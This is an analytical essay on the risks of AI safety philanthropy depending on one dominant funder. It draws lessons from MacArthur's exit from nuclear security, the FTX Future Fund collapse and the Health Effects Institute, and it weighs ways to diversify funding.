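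The consultancy ORS Impact gathered evidence on MacArthur's strategy between May 2019 and June 2020. It found that grantees had produced credible proposals and contributed to some policy changes, but it saw "not a clear line of sight" to the larger goals by the deadlines. It blamed the weakening of nuclear cooperation partly on American leadership and worsening relations between countries. After a review in late 2020, MacArthur decided to end the programme earlier than planned.

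The decision surprised grantees, even though the Big Bets had always been temporary. John Tierney, who heads the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy he wasn't sure anybody he knew in the field had expected it (*MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*).

MacArthur said it left because its investments and the state of the world did not offer a path to its goal. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, also attributes Hewlett's and MacArthur's departures to a lack of measurable progress.

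The evaluation supports a narrower conclusion because it tested one strategy against fixed deadlines, and the MacArthur Foundation itself warns against using it to judge the wider nuclear field. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why the board had not adjusted its goal and moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. Slow progress explains MacArthur's decision to drop its goal for bomb materials, but not its exit from the whole field.

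Changes inside the foundation help explain that. John Palfrey became president in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller grantmaker in the same field. Rohlfing said that by mid-2020 nobody at MacArthur was left to argue for nuclear work, and that the new leadership thought climate and social justice more relevant. Her organisation was among MacArthur's largest grantees and she did not witness the decision, but the dates fit her account.

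Palfrey's general defence of ending programmes is that a foundation that never ends them can't respond to new problems or support different grantees. That is true of any foundation, but ending a programme is a bigger problem for grantees when no other funder is of similar size.

Both explanations are probably right. A programme that misses its targets can survive if someone senior proposes a better plan, but MacArthur's nuclear programme seems to have had no such person by then. Better work by grantees might not have saved the programme, since the evaluators had already credited grantees with real results.

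### The closing grants

The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million on 52 closing grants between 2021 and 2024. ORS Impact assessed most of them in the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), interviewing 68 people over 20 months, including grantees, other funders and nuclear experts. On the evaluation's four-point scale, "some" progress ranks below "mixed".

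| Purpose | Grants ($M) | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | 5.5 | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | 4.3 | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | 3.1 | 5 | Some |
| Support core organisations while they look for other money | 12.8 | 10 | Good |

The "good" rating for the core organisations looks generous. Nearly half of the ten had found replacement money, but the evaluators counted any amount, however small. Most were worried about keeping up their current work. A couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis, and a couple felt confident.

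Nearly 40 percent of the assessed money went to new people and new ideas, and the grants opened doors for young people and people of colour. But a few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. These are only a handful of observations, but the pattern is plausible because, when budgets shrink, organisations tend to keep senior staff whose names attract grants. A funder that recruits newcomers just before it leaves may therefore be bringing them into the jobs most likely to disappear.

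The evaluators also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that it had not engaged the public to build political power for its aims. Nuclear policy groups had mostly addressed officials and one another, which made MacArthur's exit more damaging. A group with many members can ask them for money when a foundation leaves, and the members can ask Congress to protect its work.

The interviews ended in July 2024, around the time the closing grants did, so they are better evidence of what grantees feared than of what happened to them afterwards. Grantees also had reason to soften their criticism, because MacArthur commissioned the study and Palfrey had said some Big Bet grantees might get money from future programmes. The study still contains some criticism of how the foundation left. MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should plan the end of a programme from the start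 and be clear about it.

### Nuclear funding since MacArthur left

In June 2022 Toma expected the immediate loss to be small. Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security, and MacArthur's closing grants would continue until 2023. She estimated a gap of about $5 million a year after that. But Longview's plan also depended on a single donor, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022. Longview was left with about $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023.

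The next attempt came in April 2025, when Carnegie Corporation of New York (now the Andrew Carnegie Foundation) organised a group of funders called the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie Corporation's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million to start it. The first call drew nearly 500 applications, and the consortium awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the proposals the consortium considered promising at over $68 million, so the awards covered about 8 percent of that amount.

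Carnegie is now the field's largest private funder. In January 2026 it announced $8.2 million in grants to 20 organisations (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). About $3 million of this was for consortium projects, which was more than half of the consortium's first round. Funders cooperate more than they did in 2020, but the field still relies heavily on one of them.

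Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts total philanthropic funding in 2026 at about $45 million a year worldwide and says that other funders never fully replaced MacArthur's money. Toma's total from before MacArthur left was $47 million. The two figures probably don't cover the same things, because another estimate had the total falling from $50 million to $30 million when MacArthur left. If they did, the field would have recovered nearly all the lost dollars, though not their purchasing power. The field has probably regained some of its funding, but it is hard to tell how much without totals measured the same way over time.

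Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Nobody seems to have counted the jobs lost, so that forecast is untested. She also saw an opportunity in the exit. She argued that some funders keep weak organisations on "philanthropic life-support" for years, and that a shock can push those groups to merge or close. Whether a shock removes the weakest groups or only those with the fewest donors depends on how the remaining funders choose which groups to support.

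### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. It planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). The awards included $15 million for Longview and $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

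The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Unlike MacArthur's grantees, who had about three years to prepare, the Future Fund's grantees had no notice.

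Multi-year promises did not protect grantees. The Bankman-Fried family's foundation promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million in three instalments, but put the last two on hold after paying the first. ProPublica said it would continue the work with other resources, which a new organisation with one donor could not have done.

Grantees who had already received their money also risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators recover some payments made before its collapse, including gifts made while it was insolvent. Even a charity that accepted such a gift in good faith may have to return it, because it gave nothing of value in exchange. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described grantees who had no money, or had money they feared having to repay. In December 2023 Effective Ventures,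 the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

Careful checks on donors could help. The fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. Its trustees examined the donor and turned the offer down, so it had no money from the fund to lose or return.

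Coefficient Giving invited some of the stranded grantees to apply for funding. But its own resources had shrunk that year as Meta's shares lost about two-thirds of their value, and Kahn put Dustin Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion. Coefficient raised its standard for new grants just as more groups needed help. Even so, the field still had its largest funder in 2022, and no other funder could do the same for grantees if Coefficient itself left.

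### Which AI safety groups could survive

Two nuclear policy groups give a rough idea of how much funding an organisation can lose and survive. The Arms Control Association received $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was losing $335,000 a year, or 28 percent of its budget of about $1.2 million, according to *'A big blow'*, an appeal to its supporters (Tierney, 2021). Tierney later told Inside Philanthropy that the Center was "very stable", and it was still publishing in November 2026. Both groups could also ask individual donors for money. Losing a quarter of its budget therefore seems survivable for an established group, though groups that closed don't publish accounts of how they coped.

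RAND would easily survive Coefficient's exit because most of its money comes from elsewhere, but its AI programmes might not. Toma advised new nuclear funders to look for cases like this, where an organisation can cover its basic costs but may have to cut a promising programme. CSET is in a similar position, because Georgetown University would carry on without Coefficient but would have no obligation to fund the centre.

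Large specialist groups would have the most trouble replacing a major funder that left. Coefficient's grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI are so large that few other funders could replace them. The Horizon Institute has also relied heavily on Good Ventures, and each cohort of fellows commits it to up to two years of salaries.

Small policy groups would be easier to rescue one at a time, but if fifty of them applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the same month, most would fail. Groups that Good Ventures declines to fund, including some conservative ones, would lose no grants, but they would have to compete with Coefficient's former grantees for the remaining money.

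#### How long reserves last

Suppose a policy group spends $500,000 a month, which equals its income, and has $3 million in reserve, enough for six months. One funder supplies 60 percent of its income and leaves. The group still receives $200,000 a month, so it runs a deficit of $300,000 and its reserve lasts ten months. In general,

months of survival = reserve in months of spending ÷ share of income lost,

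or 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10, if the group neither cuts its spending nor finds new money. The table shows what changes this, counting from the day the group learns of the exit.

| What happens | Months until the reserve runs out |
|---|---|
| No notice and no cuts | 10 |
| No notice, but spending falls by 30 percent after four months | 16 |
| A year's notice and no cuts | 22 |
| A year's notice, and new donors replace half the lost income by the end of it | 32 |
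| No notice, and the group must return the last year's grant | 0 |

The last row is the FTX case. The lost grant is worth $3.6 million a year, more than the whole reserve. A year's notice helps even if the group does nothing with it, because the money continues for another 12 months. It helps much more if the group uses that time to find other donors.

But reserves are expensive. If Coefficient gave its AI grantees enough to replace six months of its current grants, it would spend about $500 million, half of what it expected to spend on AI in 2026. Many funders would rather pay for work now, especially if they think the important decisions on AI are only a few years away.

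#### A fall in AI share prices

Unlike one funder's exit, a crash in technology shares would hit several donors at once. Manifund's table puts AI safety funding in 2026 at about $1.85 billion. If technology shares fell by half and every funder cut its grants in proportion, the field would lose about $930 million, nearly as much as the $1 billion it would lose if Coefficient left and the other funders stayed. The funders that might step in after an exit would also have less to give.

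Donors don't have to cut grants in proportion to their losses, though, and 2022 is mildly reassuring. Moskovitz kept giving when Meta's shares collapsed that year. The shares recovered the following year, and his AI grants later grew to several times their earlier size. Good Ventures is now less able to keep giving through a similar fall.

Reserves protect a group better against a temporary drop in grants than against a funder's permanent exit. A group with a good reserve can keep its staff if grants fall for 18 months and then recover. If the funder never comes back, the reserve only pays for a slower closure or a longer search for new donors.

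#### Notice and multi-year grants

MacArthur's closing grants were about $10 million a year, half to two-thirds of what it had been giving. If Coefficient left on the same terms, it would spend $1.5 billion to $2 billion on AI over its last three years in the field. Good Ventures could probably afford this if it lost interest in AI, but perhaps not if it left because its wealth had collapsed.

The form of a grant also affects how exposed a grantee is to losing its funder. A three-year grant paid in instalments protects the grantee if the funder's priorities change, provided the funder keeps its word. It gives little protection if the funder becomes insolvent, as ProPublica's did. A grant paid in full at the start protects against both, though the grantee could still lose the money if it came from fraud. But paying upfront gives the funder less leverage if the work goes badly, and leaves the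 grantee to manage the money, possibly without anyone trained to do it.

Coefficient could also commit in advance to a minimum notice period, say two years for any group that gets more than half its budget from it. A general assurance of goodwill would not be enough, since MacArthur's grantees were surprised when a programme ended even though it had a time limit from the beginning. The commitment would have to state the length of notice, what share of the old grant would continue, and whether it still applied if Good Ventures lost most of its wealth. It would also depend on the foundation's willingness to honour it. Two of the three members of Good Ventures' board are the donors, so it is less likely than MacArthur to change direction because of a new president, but more exposed to a change in one couple's views or circumstances.

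## Ways to diversify funding, and what they cost

Reserves and notice periods give a group time to cope when a dominant funder leaves, but the group remains dependent until then. Diversifying its funding reduces the dependence itself. People use the word "diversify" for four different changes, and each solves a different problem:

- **Donors.** If more people own the money, one donor's change of mind, scandal or unpopularity does less harm.
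- **Decision-makers.** If more people can approve a grant, a good project has a better chance when one grantmaker overlooks it or has no time to read the proposal.
- **Viewpoints.** If the people who approve grants disagree about what matters, the field is less likely to neglect a question or hear only one answer to it.
- **Wealth sources.** If the donors' fortunes rest on different assets, a fall in AI shares does less damage, and fewer donors have a stake in the companies that the field studies.

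A field can gain donors and decision-makers without gaining new sources of money or a wider range of views. If 20 Anthropic employees each choose their own grants, the field has 20 donors deciding separately, but their money comes from one company and they may well agree about AI.

The table shows what each of the main methods adds. "Depends" means that the result turns on who the new donors or evaluators are.

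| Method | Donors | Decision-makers | Viewpoints | Wealth sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one funder's share | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| Matching grants | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| Pooled fund | Yes | No | Little | Depends |
| Regranting | No | Yes | Depends | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's process | Few | Yes | Partly | No |
| Membership income | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
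| Government grants | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Endowment | No | Yes | Little | If invested broadly |

### A limit on one funder's share

A funder or a grantee can set a maximum share of the budget that may come from one source. Suppose an organisation has a budget of $10 million, gets $7 million of it from one funder, and adopts a limit of 40 percent. It has three simple ways to comply:

| Choice | Main grant ($M) | Other income ($M) | Budget ($M) |
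|---|---|---|---|
| Today, at 70 percent | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Keep the budget level | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Keep the whole grant | 7 | 10.5 | 17.5 |
| Find no new donors | 2 | 3 | 5 |

To keep its budget level, the organisation must double its other income. To keep the whole grant, it must raise its other income to three and a half times the present amount. If it finds no new donors, the main grant falls by $5 million and the organisation loses half its budget, although the funder was willing to pay. In general,

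largest permitted grant = other income × limit ÷ (1 − limit),

so under a 40 percent limit each dollar from elsewhere permits about 67 cents from the main funder.

Other funders expected to give about $850 million to AI safety in 2026. By the same formula, if every grantee adopted a 40 percent limit and no new money arrived, Coefficient Giving could place at most about $570 million of its $1 billion. The field would lose at least $430 million a year to protect itself against the possible loss of $1 billion. That is a poor bargain unless Coefficient is quite likely to leave soon or its dominance does serious damage while it stays.

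A limit makes more sense if it tightens gradually, for example from 70 percent to 40 percent over four years, and exempts new organisations, which usually start with one backer. It also works better for policy groups, whose credibility depends on who pays them, than for a laboratory that mainly needs computers. But the limit doesn't ensure that donors are independent of each other. An organisation could meet it with money from three donors who all hold Anthropic shares and follow Coefficient's advice.

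### Matching grants

In a matching grant, a funder promises to add money for each dollar the grantee raises elsewhere. Coefficient has occasionally offered a one-to-one match. Matching rewards fundraising without taking anything away from a group that fails at it.

Matching lowers dependence slowly, though. Suppose the organisation above keeps its $7 million grant and raises another $5 million, which its funder matches. The budget doubles to $20 million, but the funder's share falls only from 70 to 60 percent. A one-for-one match can't bring that share below half, however much the organisation raises. A funder who wants to become less dominant has to let new donations replace part of its grant.

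Matching grants also favour groups that are good at attracting donors, which may not be the groups doing the most useful work. If the funder would have given the money anyway, the promise to match misleads other donors about what their gifts achieve.

Anthropic has added three dollars to each dollar its early employees donated, and the company says roughly half its employees take part in donation matching, Olson reports. The scheme could produce many new donors with their own views on whom to fund, but it also makes more of the field's money depend on how well one company does.

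### Pooled funds and regranting

A pooled fund combines several donors' money and lets one team spend it. The Astralis Foundation and AISTOF work this way in AI safety, as does the consortium Carnegie set up for nuclear work. If one donor leaves, the fund shrinks, but grantees keep the same contact and application process. Joining a pool also costs a donor with no staff far less than starting a foundation.

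However, when ten donors pool their money in one fund, one judgement replaces ten possible ones. American climate foundations pooled money through ClimateWorks to pursue a shared plan, and the whole network shared the plan's blind spots. Pooling also hides which donor supports which group. A conservative think tank that wants to show conservative backing gains little from a grant by a fund with mixed or unnamed donors.

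Regranting does the opposite, because it passes one donor's money to several people who choose grants separately. Manifund's regrantors make their decisions in public, and a grant can take only days. In 2025 the platform made 234 grants totaling about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000, while Coefficient's listed AI grants averaged about $1.8 million. Small, quick grants suit new researchers and untested ideas, which a team handling $100 million proposals may never get to. But investigating a $26,000 grant as carefully as a large one would cost too much, so regrantors have to rely more on what they already know about applicants, which puts people without contacts among them at a disadvantage.

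Regrantors protect grantees against one grantmaker's bad judgement but not against the donor's bankruptcy, because the regrantors all depend on the same donor's money.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the most elaborate method of dividing control of one donor's money among many judges, called the S-process (short for "simulation process").

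Each evaluator, or "recommender", reads the applications and states how valuable money would be to each group. In the basic version, they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how fast the value falls in between. They meet to discuss their disagreements and revise the numbers. The donor decides how much money to entrust to each recommender. A program then simulates the recommenders taking turns spending $1,000 on whatever they value most at that point.

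Suppose Ana has $160,000 to allocate and Ben has $60,000. Ana values the first dollar to a think tank at 10 points and the first dollar to a law clinic at 5. She thinks each group could use up to $200,000, with the value of a further dollar falling steadily to zero. Ben thinks the clinic is excellent and the think tank worthless, so he gives all his money to the clinic. Ana then funds the think tank until its next dollar is worth no more to her than the clinic's, and splits the rest between them. In total, she gives the think tank $140,000 and the clinic $20,000. If both had to approve every grant, the think tank would get nothing.

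The process therefore tends to fund projects that one recommender is excited about, even if the others are unenthusiastic. This is deliberate, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). That round recommended $19 million of Jaan Tallinn's money and had twelve recommenders: six on a main track, three on a track concerned with fairness and three on one concerned with freedom. The process also directed $1.7 million by simulating an average recommender.

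The tracks funded very different groups. Of the 80 organisations on the published list, 54 got money from only one track and three got money from all of them, excluding the simulated average. Brown University's AI Governance Lab received $326,000, all from the fairness track, while the training programme MATS received $639,000, all from the main track. The fairness and freedom tracks directed 29 percent of the recommended money. Some of the difference in funding may reflect a division of labour rather than disagreement, but it is still decent evidence that choosing evaluators for their different concerns changes who gets funded.

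Tallinn still had a lot of control. He was the round's only donor, set the weight of each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also lets donors make grants that the process did not endorse. In an earlier round worth $9.6 million, Tallinn picked the recommenders from a list of candidates, partly at random. Most of the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding, though SFF has no formal tie to the movement. Several evaluators from one social circle may add less variety than you would expect from their number.

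The method also takes a lot of time. The recommenders in that earlier round held four meetings of several hours each, on top of the reading, research and calls with applicants. Lightcone Commons, which uses the same process, is trying to shorten it so it can run four rounds a year.

### Members, governments and endowments

Small donations come from many people whose wealth has little to do with AI, and these members can also give a group political support that no foundation can buy. But replacing $3 million a year at $100 per member takes 30,000 members, and recruiting them costs money long before it raises any. Members may also prefer vivid campaigns to a paper on how to inspect a data centre. Membership income therefore suits an advocacy group that already wants a public following much better than it suits a technical institute.

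Government grants can be large, and they don't depend on the value of a donor's shares. European peace research survived the end of the Cold War partly because of them. But government grants can also end suddenly. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled many university grants midway. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* describes a cancelled grant to Jane Clougherty of Drexel University, who was studying how extreme heat and air pollution together affect children's health in New York State. She had tenure and could carry on, but a group that paid its staff from such a grant might have had to dismiss them. Government funding poses a further difficulty for AI policy researchers, who are often judging the government's own decisions.

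An organisation with an endowment doesn't need to have its grants renewed. It invests a large gift and lives on the returns, so its analysts have no reason to soften a paper before a funder's next decision. At a spending rate of 5 percent a year, a $10 million annual budget requires a $200 million endowment. Endowing ten such groups would take $2 billion, about what Coefficient was on track to give to all its causes in 2026.

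A fund that the organisation spends down over ten years is far cheaper. If it earns 4 percent a year above inflation, about $81 million will pay $10 million a year for a decade. It may be the better choice for donors who expect the important decisions on AI to come soon. Either kind of fund must sell any AI shares it receives, or the organisation will still depend on the industry. The donor gives up the power to stop paying for bad work, and the organisation may keep following its founders' views after the evidence stops supporting them.

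### The Health Effects Institute

AI companies could pay for research on their own products without choosing the researchers. The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has tried to do this with carmakers since 1980.

A 1977 law required vehicle companies to test the health effects of emissions. Daniel Greenbaum, who was president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), recalls in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022) that the companies and the EPA then produced "dueling, defensive science" that settled nothing. He says the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed that there had to be a better way and set up HEI as a joint institute.

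#### How the design works

The EPA and the industry share the core funding. Both must accept the board's members, none of whom may currently work for a sponsor. The board appoints two separate committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. One committee runs open competitions for research money and oversees the studies. The other takes no part in the studies, but reviews the results and publishes a commentary with them.

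Sponsors can suggest priorities for each five-year plan, but have no say in choosing, supervising or reviewing studies. HEI publishes negative results as well as positive ones, and can demand all the underlying data. It also takes no policy positions, as Greenbaum told Congress (*Testimony of Daniel S. Greenbaum*, 2012). The board feared that if HEI recommended a policy, people would read its later findings as a defence of that recommendation.

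#### How it fared

*Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gave an early assessment of HEI. By then 24 vehicle and engine makers were contributing, and HEI had 49 projects under way at a cost of about $15 million. Officials at the EPA and in the industry considered its work credible and objective, and each federal dollar bought two dollars of research. The EPA rated at least 44 percent of the research as highly relevant to its current decisions. The rest may have been useful later, but scientists who choose their own studies won't always address a regulator's immediate questions.

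In *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, Jasanoff (1992), an independent scholar, points to a carbon monoxide study that the EPA asked HEI to carry out after problems came to light in an agency consultant's research. HEI's results, published in 1989, caused no political controversy despite that history. Congress was impressed enough to give HEI $2 million for asbestos research, and HEI set up a sister organisation that industry and the EPA also funded jointly.

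HEI faced a harder test in the 1990s over the Harvard Six Cities study, which had followed more than 8,000 adults and found that people in the dirtiest city were 26 percent more likely to die early than people in the cleanest. When the EPA used the study to justify strict limits on fine particles, industry groups accused Harvard of hiding its data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it gave the records to HEI. HEI's scientists spent three years reanalyzing the data and confirmed the findings in 2000, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012). In a sample of about 250 records, their audit found only two with discrepancies in the date of death.

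The reanalysis did not end the political fight. The government had approved the new limits in 1997 without waiting for it. In 1999 Congress made university scientists with federal grants share their data on request. Fifteen years after the dispute, one prominent critic still wanted the Six Cities data made public.

Industry money did not keep HEI from funding research with unwelcome results either. RNRF's *New U.S. study reports health effects at air pollution levels below current standards* reports that a later HEI-funded study of 68 million Americans found harm at pollution levels that the law allowed. This is strong evidence against simple capture by carmakers, though one study can't rule out subtler effects on which questions HEI asks.

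#### An uneven balance of funders

The recent accounts in the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) show what happens when one of two main sponsors gives less.

| Income, year to June | 2024 ($M) | 2025 ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grant for the air pollution programme | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Industry contributions | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Other | 1.0 | 0.6 |
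| **Total** | **13.0** | **13.3** |

The EPA's core grant fell by almost half, although total income looks steady. The grant had averaged $5 million a year from 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If all the industry money in the table went to the core programme, industry supplied about 55 percent of the joint funding in 2024 and 70 percent in 2025. HEI spent more than it received in both years, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million.

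The cause of the fall isn't clear. The EPA has since begun to dismantle its 1,500-person research arm, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA plan to dismantle research office raises alarm about politicizing science*, and that makes a recovery less likely. HEI's committees still choose the studies, so a change in funding shares doesn't necessarily change the science. But HEI's reputation depends on balanced funding, so one side can put it at risk by leaving.

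#### Would it work for AI?

In an AI version, a government agency and the large AI companies would each pay half, and scientists who work for neither would choose the tests. This would work best for empirical questions, such as whether a safeguard stops a model from helping with a biological weapon. Jasanoff thinks that expert bodies settle disputes only when the question is narrow and a defined group of specialists already studies it. Whether to license AI companies isn't that kind of question, and an institute that takes no policy positions couldn't advise on it, so policy groups would still need other donors.

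Some of the conditions that produced HEI are also missing for AI. The law already required carmakers to pay for testing, so they had a reason to want results that the EPA would accept. The two sponsors also distrusted each other, and each could expose the other's attempts to interfere. Joint funding would protect much less against interference if a government wanted AI to grow as fast as AI companies wanted it to. This kind of research could also be too slow, because the Six Cities reanalysis took three years and a company may replace a model several times in that period.

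### The case for several large funders

In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, argued that two organisations the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as large. He expected AI fortunes to bring at least $37 billion into philanthropy and saw this as a rare chance to create rivals to Coefficient and GiveWell. He didn't want either of them to shrink.

Some of his reasons are familiar, such as the danger of one scandal or one grantmaker's blind spot. He also argued that no single organisation is suited to every size of grant. A $100 million proposal and a $100,000 one need different deadlines, checks and tolerance for failure, so small groups can run out of money while waiting on a process designed for large grants. He has also sat in strategy meetings where a charity's staff asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. This is an anecdote, but it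 matches what nuclear analysts said about their own funders.

His other main argument was about capacity. Coefficient and GiveWell together directed about $1.4 billion in 2025, and he doubted that a large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year. By that rule, they could direct about $2.8 billion the next year, and the rest of the new money would go unspent. Coefficient's AI grants have since more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, though its total giving was on course to about double.

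Lewars has a stake in the answer. His firm advises the donors he was addressing and, as he pointed out, he manages a fund that could grow if they followed his advice. He also set out the main objections.

**Experienced grantmakers are scarce.** New foundations may hire them away from existing ones. If a new foundation hires Coefficient's best investigator, for example, the field gains a decision-maker but no capacity. New foundations' early grants will probably also be worse. Lewars accepts both problems as temporary. He suggests that donors expand funds that already give away tens of millions of dollars, and consider a new body only if they plan to give more than about $100 million. That helps, but two or three years of weaker grants are a serious drawback if time is short in AI policy.

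**Several organisations cost more to run than one.** Each needs lawyers, accountants and investigators, and two funders may pay for the same project by mistake. Suppose it costs $20,000 to investigate a $1 million proposal. One funder would spend 2 percent of the grant on this, while five investigating it separately would spend 10 percent in total. They can save money by sharing their notes, but then they are more likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Lewars thinks the gain in independent judgement is worth the expense. That is probably true for large grants, but for small ones the applicant's time may matter more than the funders'.

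**New funders may hire people who all think alike.** If every new foundation recruits from effective altruism, the field gets more decision-makers but few new viewpoints. Lewars replies that there are plenty of capable people elsewhere, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who had recently lost their jobs. His example fits global health better than AI policy, where the equivalent would be former regulators, arms inspectors or congressional staff. His reply shows that foundations could hire more widely, but it doesn't establish whether they will.

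#### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection to diversifying funding is that it can make harmful projects more likely to go ahead. When several funders can each act alone, a project proceeds if any one of them likes it, so the most optimistic funder decides. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In AI safety, the project might be research that also helps someone build a more dangerous system, or a clumsy campaign that turns legislators against regulation.

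Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one and a 70 percent chance of recognising a good one, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of n funders backs the harmful project is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Arrangement | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 70% |
| Five funders, any one can act | 41% | 99.8% |
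| Fifteen funders, any one can act | 79% | almost 100% |
| Five funders, two must agree | 8% | 97% |

With five independent funders instead of one, the harmful project is four times as likely to go ahead, while the good project almost always gets funded. If two of the five must agree, the harmful project is less likely to go ahead than with one funder, and the good project is more likely to be funded. These numbers are invented, and funders who share staff and sources would make more of the same errors, which would reduce both the added risk and the benefit of having several funders.

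Lewars's reply fits the last row. He expects fewer than 15 large new funders, not hundreds, and thinks that funders who discuss their decisions can restrain one another, while a lone funder has no peer to dissuade it from a mistake. His argument is persuasive only if funders actually do this. In SFF's 2024 round, two recommenders publicly disowned a grant to the Charter Cities Institute, but the institute still got $119,000, all from the freedom track. The grant may have been a good one, but the process gave the two objectors no way to block a grant that one supporter wanted.

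Requiring a second supporter for every project would bring back the delays that adding funders was meant to remove. It would be more sensible to require one only for projects that could do lasting damage to others, and to let any funder act alone on a training course or a data set. Funders would have to agree in advance which projects are dangerous, and they may disagree about that.

On balance, Lewars makes a good case for having perhaps three to ten large funders with different staff, but a much weaker case for dividing the money among as many funders as possible.

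### Has Coefficient become less dominant?

Coefficient Giving itself asked for more funders in October 2025. It acknowledged that much of the field's money came from it and Good Ventures, and said that other funders could correct its blind spots and support work it had missed. It offered to build grant portfolios for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year, and to introduce them to other experts and to funds it doesn't control, including Longview's and AISTOF.

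At that time it usually advised donors separately. Since it took its new name the following month, it has organised its work into funds that several donors can join. This makes giving easier and reduces Coefficient's reliance on Good Ventures. But for a grantee, the same staff still decide, as in any pooled fund. Donors who give directly also add little independent judgement if they follow Coefficient's list.

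Coefficient's share of AI safety funding seems to have fallen from about 72 percent in 2025 to about 54 percent in 2026. Its own AI giving more than doubled, but the total from everyone else grew faster, from about $157 million to about $850 million. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million, the least certain of these figures, accounts for over a third of that increase.

The October appeal probably caused little of this. The OpenAI Foundation had its own reasons to start giving, and rising AI fortunes would have brought in donors anyway. The new money has also increased the number of donors more than the variety of their sources of wealth, since much of it comes from the same industry.

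Nobody has published how much of the other funders' money follows Coefficient's recommendations. If $100 million of their $850 million did, Coefficient's staff would have influenced about 59 percent of the field's grants by value in 2026, not 54 percent. Coefficient could resolve this uncertainty by publishing how much outside donors gave on its advice each year.
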